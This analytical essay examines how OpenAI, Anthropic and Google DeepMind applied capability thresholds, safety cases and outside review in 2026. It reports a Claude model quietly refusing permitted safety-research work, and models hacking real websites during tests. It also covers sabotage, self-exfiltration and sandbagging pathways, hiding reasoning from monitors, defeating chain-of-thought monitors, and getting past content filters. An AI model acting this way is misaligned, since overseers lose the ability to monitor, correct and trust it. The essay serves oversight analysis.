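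The dates strengthen this criticism. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. In August, it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, but it didn't place Astra at Critical for another 25 days. If it had applied February's standard, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August. OpenAI resumed its largest training run four days before it made the designation. In the statement that placed Astra at Critical, it also declared the safeguards good enough for release.

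OpenAI's best defence is that the rule's wording requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards and controls. OpenAI says it had set its new requirements by the end of August. If those requirements amount to a Critical standard, the duty to halt ended before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Between 7 August and 1 September, the policy's provision for models that might reach Critical called for extra safeguards, and OpenAI added them. The policy does not require OpenAI to publish its standard or get outside approval for it.

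This defence probably fits the wording of the policy, but it lets a company avoid the halt altogether by waiting to declare a model Critical until its safeguards are ready. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the decision for this reason, and it did gather important evidence in those weeks. But an outsider could not have told a deliberate delay from a careful investigation. The rule would be harder to avoid if it took effect as soon as the company could not rule out that a model was Critical.

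Altman's own explanation relied less on the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This promise is broader than the policy's rule and depends on the company's judgement of its own progress. It also describes OpenAI's response better than the word "halt" does, because the company restricted its work and strengthened its protections after the test results but did not stop developing Astra.

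### Claude Mythos Preview

Five months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic had made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available to selected organisations instead of the public. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, and Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public over its hacking abilities. None of the policy's four thresholds covers help with cyberattacks, so no score on a hacking test could have triggered a restriction.

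Both companies reserved their model's strongest hacking abilities for a limited group and sold a safer version more widely, even though only OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks. This suggests that a company's own view of the danger can matter as much as its written rule.

The rule made more difference inside the company. OpenAI's policy also required safeguards during training and testing, when limiting who can buy a model does not control what the model does. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reported. In August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

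Outsiders can also check a company's conduct against a written rule. Critics can accuse OpenAI of bending its rule because the policy contains the words "halt further development". Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview may have been just as cautious, but Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking any rule about cyberattacks, and it could choose differently with its next model.

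## Evidence from models at work: the AI research threshold

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for help with cyberattacks, but it has one for automated AI research. If AI systems did much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities of every other kind could arrive before developers had safeguards for them. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met this threshold. Most of the evidence came from inside the company, where staff use the models every day, and Anthropic did not point to a test that a model had passed.

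Developers used to rely on research-engineering tasks to assess this threat, but the models got too good at them. Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were all close to saturation by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. Once a model passes every task, the scores can't be used to distinguish a good assistant from a model that could replace a whole department. The tasks also come with a clear goal and automatic grading, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth trying. Even in ordinary programming, test results can overstate a model's ability. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified.

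Observing real use is more realistic here than in biology, because AI research happens in the developer's own offices, while no developer can watch a terrorist use its model. The developer can ask its researchers how much the model helps, count what they produce and measure how fast each new model improves on the last. But these records are among the company's most valuable secrets.

### Doubling the pace of progress

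Anthropic's current policy gives two ways to meet its AI research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One is for the company to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for it to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

To judge whether the pace has doubled, Anthropic has to compare it both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Finally, it must seem likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

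The policy's example of a doubling is a year that brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. The February 2026 wording was looser, and readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities.

Doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress, because progress also depends on things that researchers can't speed up, such as the computing power available for experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers' work W and computing power C matter equally, so that the pace of progress is proportional to √(W × C). If a model doubles everyone's productivity and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. To double the pace, the model would have to make researchers four times as productive. So even if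 staff accurately report in a survey that they work twice as fast, that isn't evidence that the company has met the threshold.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's earlier policy had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. The company's models had nearly saturated its tests, so it asked its employees whether the models had reached the lower threshold.

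Heavy users of Opus 4.5 at Anthropic estimated how much more productive the model made them. The median estimate was twice as productive and the mean was more than three times, according to figures quoted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. The mean is so much higher because a few people gave very high estimates.

In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based this finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic acknowledged how subjective this judgement had become, and had already decided not to rely on it alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 together with its finding. Later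 that month, it rewrote the policy and removed the threshold for entry-level work.

A survey of 16 people is weak evidence about a whole company. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had given the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (95% confidence; 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17). In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

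METR had a further reason to distrust such surveys. In 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the finding that the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

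That trial used tools from early 2025, and there is no reason to expect today's models to slow people down. But people still misjudge how much time the models save them, because they notice the time they save on typing more readily than the time they spend checking, waiting and correcting.

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In the illustration above, a twelvefold productivity gain would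 make progress about 3.5 times as fast, whereas METR estimated that it was about twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains or Anthropic's research has tighter bottlenecks than that formula allows, and the polls are not enough to tell which.

### Counting code

A company can avoid relying on people's memory and mood by counting what they produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged, or added to the shared version of the software, eight times as much code per day as before AI.

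Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, examines what this implies. Suppose researchers used to spend half of their time writing code, and each result needed a fixed amount of it. If a model made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other half of the job and produce twice as many results, with twice as much code. The amount of code could not rise eightfold under those assumptions, so Anthropic's researchers must be using more code for each result. That makes sense if code now takes much less effort to write and extra code is still useful. Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He works at METR, and some of his colleagues disagree.

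The weak point in the argument is the value of the extra code. A commenter on Kwa's post described work in which AI made it easier to try out product ideas, but good ones turned up about as often as before. If most of Anthropic's additional code were of that kind, the company could merge eight times as much and get only slightly more research done. Even if Kwa's conclusion is right, it concerns individual productivity and doesn't show that AI progress has doubled.

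### Measuring the pace directly

The threshold is about how fast models improve, so the most direct evidence is a trend line of their abilities. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to an online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

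The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who took different tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b. In the method's usual form, the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, Anthropic can estimate a new model's ability from harder tests after the old ones have become too easy. Saturation is therefore less of a problem than it is for a single benchmark, as long as someone keeps adding difficult tests.

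To look for acceleration, analysts plot ability against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a bend. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the bend and 19 points a year after it, progress became 1.9 times as fast.

The estimates that Anthropic and METR published in the second half of 2026 were close to the threshold.

| Published | Where | Estimated pace compared with the past |
|---|---|---|
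| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Less than 2 times |
| 22 September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |

The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't mean that research sped up that much in six weeks. The figure for Opus 5.5 was a minimum, and METR's estimate was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still see the recent trend as a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but a reader of system cards could not have known this.

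When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, it had not designated Opus 5.5 or any other current model as exceeding the threshold. That position was defensible given the estimate in Opus 5.5's model card, but the estimate was "at least 1.5", so the actual figure could be 2 or more.

### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, counts of code and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such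 work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It learned that AI was mostly assisting researchers, not doing research alone, but saw signs that this would soon change. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had shifted several times during the work.

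The threshold also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. That would be well short of a doubling, but the policy requires only that AI explain a substantial part, and 80% clearly qualifies.

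It is less clear whether the pace has doubled, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. The result also depends on the comparison period. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20% faster, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

METR thought that a trend line on such an index might also exaggerate the real improvement, because the index measures tasks that a computer can check, and those are the tasks on which developers can most easily train a model. A point on the scale has no natural meaning either, so the move from 150 to 160 may represent more or less useful ability than the move from 100 to 110. Gaining twice as many points a year therefore may not mean twice as much progress.

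METR also gave reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, including that automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. The index, the interviews and the surveys all have serious but different faults, so it is some evidence for the estimate that METR found them all consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the assessment, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

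The finding surprised some experts. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an increase of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review of how Anthropic's August Risk Report dealt with automated research. Anthropic had written that AI had made its research significantly faster and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk at "low", though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reported that the company was less confident than before because its best tests had saturated.

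METR had read the unredacted version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated that the unredacted figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the number was to the limit of 2. The uncertainty METR later found is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

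The problem here was disclosure rather than a wrong result. Anthropic and METR had the same figures and broadly agreed about them, but the public did not have the figure itself. A company that reports only which side of a threshold it is on can leave out the most important information.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. They did, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

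Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

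That argument is serious, and it is stronger here than for biology scores, which rarely help an attacker. A chart showing which research methods had worked could save a competitor months. But the argument doesn't cover everything METR said it could not discuss, which included forecasts of future models' results. Such a forecast might reveal Anthropic's commercial plans, but a competitor would learn much less from it about how to carry them out.

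Publishing more might not have settled the matter either. METR said that much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Other reviewers with the same access could have reached a different conclusion, but so far the public has only METR's. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let a second group review it without making the details public.

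### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic told investors about the threshold in stages. In its 26 October filing, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

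In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Zinner observes that the statements in the card and the filing can both be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

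Companies have good reason to take expectations into account, because by the time a benchmark shows that a new model is unusually strong, the research behind it is months old and staff are already using its successor. A company that waited until the trend was certain would be deciding about work it had already finished. Anthropic had especially good reason to act early, since it had just admitted to noticing an acceleration too late. It had also acted before it had proof with Claude Opus 4, as OpenAI had with ChatGPT agent.

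But an expectation is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Outsiders would have been no better able to object if it had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same forecasts, so the rule works as a precaution only while the forecasters want to be cautious.

### What the determination changed

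The decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent put specific safeguards in place before release. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the research threshold triggers only the company's own programme of security research, record-keeping and testing. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development records for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined, which pay outsiders who report weaknesses. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. McCandlish had promised a report on the speed of progress and on where the company stood under its policy.

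The policy's conditional duty to delay covers only models that cross this threshold. Anthropic had described a trend but had not named such a model, so it isn't obvious that the duty applied to anything.

External review is the main check on all of this. For the threshold, Anthropic plans to report its progress and findings in its Risk Reports, subject to outside review. Its policy has rules on how to select reviewers, when they get access and what they should cover. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but METR reviewed parts of it.

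That review is a fair example of what the rule can achieve. METR saw the unredacted text, found that the public version gave too mild an impression, and was able to publish the 1.97 figure. It did so almost twelve weeks after Anthropic issued the report, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

When Anthropic explained its rewritten policy in February, it said it had originally expected to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. A sentence in a securities filing, with most of the supporting evidence withheld, is poorly suited to that purpose. METR's public estimate, which was possible because Anthropic gave METR access, is better suited.

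### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 places a model at High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

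Google DeepMind's thresholds look more like Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version of its framework, one level applied to AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. Another applied to a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

Both companies' published evidence has relied more on research-engineering tests. These tests can help rule out an automated researcher, but they can't measure whether a company's progress has sped up. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it provides no estimate for either competitor. OpenAI has said only that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

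The companies' definitions of acceleration also trigger different obligations. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic's threshold mainly requires research and reporting. But OpenAI's measure of pace requires a fivefold increase that has already lasted for months, while Anthropic's requires only that the company expect a twofold increase. If OpenAI were speeding up as much as METR believes Anthropic is, it would be less than halfway to the pace that would require it to halt development.

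## The safety arguments developers have written

After a developer judges what a model can do, it still has to explain why keeping or releasing the model is acceptable. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is one of the most explicit attempts to show how such a conclusion depends on its premises. The report covers events up to 15 July and addresses three threats: misaligned models in positions where they could do great damage, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

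### Eight claims about misalignment

The first threat is a model that works inside an organisation and deliberately tampers with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic does not count honest mistakes, such as careless code. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that it does not plan to release. Anthropic then listed eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model holding back effort on safety research, planting flaws in software for a later model to use, or copying itself out of the company.

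Anthropic defines the risk as expected harm. For each kind of misalignment, it considers how likely that kind is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would not be prevented. Misalignment may be pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, or it may appear only in particular ones. Anthropic's argument has eight numbered claims, which Mowshowitz examined one by one.

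| Claim | What Anthropic concludes | How the claim relies on Claim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Anthropic has seen no sign that the known misbehaviour hides anything worse |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | It would probably have shown up in tests or in earlier models |
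| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low, with less confidence than in Claim 3 | The reasoning is the same, but rarer behaviour is easier to miss |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would need several attempts, and staff would notice at least one |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Staff would have to notice something they had missed until then |
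| 7 | The eight pathways cover the risk well enough | Not directly |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose is low | Not directly |

Anthropic defines covert capabilities as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain its models. Its tests found that the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. These results make Claim 1 an inability argument about hiding. In several later claims, Anthropic treats the absence of suspicious behaviour as reassuring, which makes sense only if the models can't hide such behaviour.

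A model that was good at hiding could also hide that skill from the testers, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may have misjudged these abilities.

A mistake in training also weakened the evidence. Anthropic relies heavily on models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. It tries to keep that reasoning from affecting grades in training, because models could otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well. But it found that graders had been exposed to the reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, and it believed this had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. Anthropic had previously thought it had removed almost all such leaks, and then found more.

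### If the first claim is false

Anthropic says in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on Claim 1. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned in certain contexts. If the model is bad at hiding the misalignment, staff would notice it 95% of the time, so finding nothing reduces the chance to about 0.1%. If the model is good at hiding it, staff would notice only 20% of the time, so finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1.6%.

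Claim 1 also affects whether staff would stop the model. If the model needs 30 attempts to do serious damage and staff have a 10% chance of catching each one, they would catch at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If hiding cut the chance per attempt to 1%, that figure would fall to 26%. With both effects combined, the chance that the model is misaligned and nobody ever catches it rises from about 0.004% to 1.2%, or roughly 275-fold.

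If Claim 1 failed, Anthropic could no longer support its conclusion that the risk is low, although the failure wouldn't show that the models were dangerous. The example with 30 attempts assumes that each is equally likely to be caught. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could predict gaps in its monitoring, and such a model could make all 30 attempts in those gaps.

Anthropic has been slow to notice problems even when its models weren't hiding them. In 141,006 test runs, its models had unintended open access to the internet, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. In another case, Claude declined to invent new ways of making models misaligned for a safety experiment, and staff discovered these partial refusals three days later while reading its notebook. Both cases make it harder to believe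 that staff would quickly notice one attempt among many, although neither involved the kind of catastrophe that Claim 5 is about.

Claim 7 has a different weakness. Mowshowitz objects that having an answer to eight listed dangers gives little assurance about unlisted ones. He points out that much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental, whereas Anthropic's pathways describe intentional harm.

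Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The higher rating was therefore a cautious adjustment and did not follow from the eight claims. Mowshowitz notes that "very low" would have been hard to defend anyway, because Claim 8 rates one part of the risk as low, and the overall risk can't be lower than that.

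The ratings have no strict definitions, so it is hard to tell how much has changed when Anthropic moves from one to another. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the rest of the card. Seven weeks later, it rated alignment risk "low" in its August report.

An outsider can follow most of this argument and see which premise to challenge, but checking the premises is harder. Mowshowitz found parts of Claim 3 difficult to evaluate from outside and thought Claim 4 rested mostly on Anthropic's own experience.

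### From biology results to remaining risk

The report's chemical and biological section begins with the models' capabilities. Anthropic reasons that a well-resourced group could already make known weapons without AI, so for known weapons it worries mainly about people with fewer resources. A model might help even a well-resourced group make new weapons. According to Benzinga, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold for new weapons and rated the risk low for both kinds. Anthropic based its conclusion about the threshold largely on the evidence in the Mythos 5 system card, including the model's poor strategic judgement.

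In a post about Fable 5's biology filters, Anthropic explained that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. The same abilities could help a medical researcher or someone developing a weapon. Anthropic therefore sold the model to the public only as Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and kept Mythos 5 for a restricted group.

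To estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, Anthropic needs evidence that the filters work. Mowshowitz observed that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding ways past them than Anthropic's other sources. If so, it is weak evidence that the filters are secure when Anthropic's own testers find no way through.

Tests of a filter also don't cover conversations that never pass through it. The conversations of about 50,000 contractors went unfiltered for eleven months because a label marked their traffic as internal. Separately, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked the records of those conversations and judged the risk to be low. It worried more that the missing filters might be a sign of similar mistakes it hadn't found.

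For new weapons, Anthropic also estimated the chance of a catastrophe. It gave any one threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and the resulting weapon a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used or escaping. Multiplied together, these figures give a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the figures would give for ten actors.

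A reader can therefore reproduce the arithmetic, but the inputs are mostly guesses. The capability results mainly affect the second figure, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model that doubled that chance would double the total, but the top of Anthropic's range is already 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz thinks the first and third figures are too low, given how often states have tried to develop such weapons and how often pathogens have escaped by accident.

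The expected damage could also be large despite the "low" rating. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The top of its range for new weapons is equivalent to a 0.2% yearly chance of an event that it expects to be at least ten times as damaging, which makes the expected damage at least twice as large.

In the same section, Anthropic changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". When it made the original rating, the filters were not running on the contractors' conversations. This correction shows that a safety argument can fail even if the capability finding is right, if the safeguards it describes are not in place everywhere.

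Anthropic's policy also requires it to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. In the report, the company cites its safety research, its support for some AI legislation, its restricted release of Mythos Preview and its openness about its own mistakes. It concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test. Capability results could not settle whether the benefits justify the risk, and the company has an obvious interest in concluding that they do.

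### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic had practised this kind of argument for almost a year. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published a pilot report on misalignment in the company's models, in which they judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. An internal review and a review by METR accompanied the report. The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, although Anthropic had concluded that the model was below the threshold at which its policy required a case about misalignment.

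The Opus 4.6 report also considered eight pathways, and Anthropic estimated the strength of the factors that made each one less likely. Anthropic also made four claims that applied to all eight. The first, as METR (2026) summarised it, was that any model trained under Anthropic's current practices in the near future was relatively unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The third was the argument from the model's inability.

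By August, the argument from inability came first. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, helps explain the change. Anthropic looked at how well the model could reason without writing its reasoning down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. It concluded that the model's ability to deceive was not strong enough to invalidate the rest of the evidence. Anthropic's trust in what it observed of the model's behaviour had come to depend on this capability result.

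The August order is more logical. Anthropic judges a model's goals mainly by watching what it does and reading what it writes, so it first needs to know whether the model could be faking good behavior. But the newer argument may not last as long, because a model's ability to hide things will probably improve as it becomes more capable, while its intentions could stay good. In December, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, another company's model, can do far more reasoning without writing it down, which suggests how quickly Claim 1 could stop being true.

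Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the published Opus 4.6 report because it thought the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Its internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers could see the removed passages. Anthropic even redacted the title of one appendix in the February Risk Report's table of contents.

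METR's reviews in early 2026 suggest what a proper check requires. METR had access to five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader with only the public report could work out the structure of Anthropic's reasoning but could not repeat METR's assessment of it.

### Google's missing safety case

Google's policy requires a safety case before general release when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind (2025) described the safety case as a detailed analysis showing how the company had reduced the risks to "manageable levels". It also said it was extending the practice to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research levels.

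Google does not appear to have published a safety case to meet this requirement, though it has published parts of what one would contain. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described looking for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give an attacker enough help to cause severe additional harm. It drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. Readers can learn from this what the tests were meant to represent, but they would still need an argument, based on the results and the safeguards, that the risk is acceptable.

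The much longer report on Gemini 4 Argon goes further. Google's summary of its findings, which Mowshowitz quotes, mentions new safeguards and a holistic risk assessment but not a safety case. Google may have decided it didn't need one, since it said only that the model might be "approaching" two Critical levels, or it may have written one and kept it private. So far, it has summarised its reasoning about these levels but has not published a safety case.

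In 2025, Google DeepMind published one safety case in full, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness to pursue hidden goals. Outside reviewers could follow the argument closely enough to find gaps in it.

The argument is harder to repeat for Argon, because Google could not rule out that the new model was approaching its Tracked Capability Level for the same two abilities. Mowshowitz summarizes the results as showing that Argon can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Google's finding doesn't refute the 2025 safety case, because the Tracked level is defined differently from the abilities in that case. But Google now has to rely more on safeguards and on evidence of how the model tends to behave. Its policy requires only a risk assessment at a Tracked level, so the company could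 make this change without writing a new safety case.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most safety cases for AI concern the release of a finished model, but when OpenAI paused its largest training run in August 2026, it had to decide when it would be safe to continue. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear reactors.

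Under OpenAI's guidelines, a developer would have to show that training does not reward a model for cheating, that the model can't escape its training environment, and that staff would notice and stop serious misbehaviour. Developers would also investigate any incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set specific "blocking thresholds". These would closely resemble the triggers METR proposed in 2023, but would be based on a model's awareness of being tested rather than on a dangerous ability.

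Capability results have a less direct role in these cases. OpenAI uses its models' abilities to decide how much protection they need, rather than to argue that they are too weak to do damage during training. In August, for example, it applied its strictest security to Astra and required closer monitoring for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI said it judges at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

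OpenAI's tests of those protections also rely on a form of inability argument. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, and their failure is evidence that the environment will hold. As with other inability arguments, the models might succeed with more attempts or might not be trying their hardest. Training adds another problem because the model may be more capable at the end of the run than any model that took part in the test. A case for continuing therefore needs a prediction of how much the model will improve, or new tests during the run.

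On 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced, seven weeks after calling them an aspiration. It added that its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions at each stage of development, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

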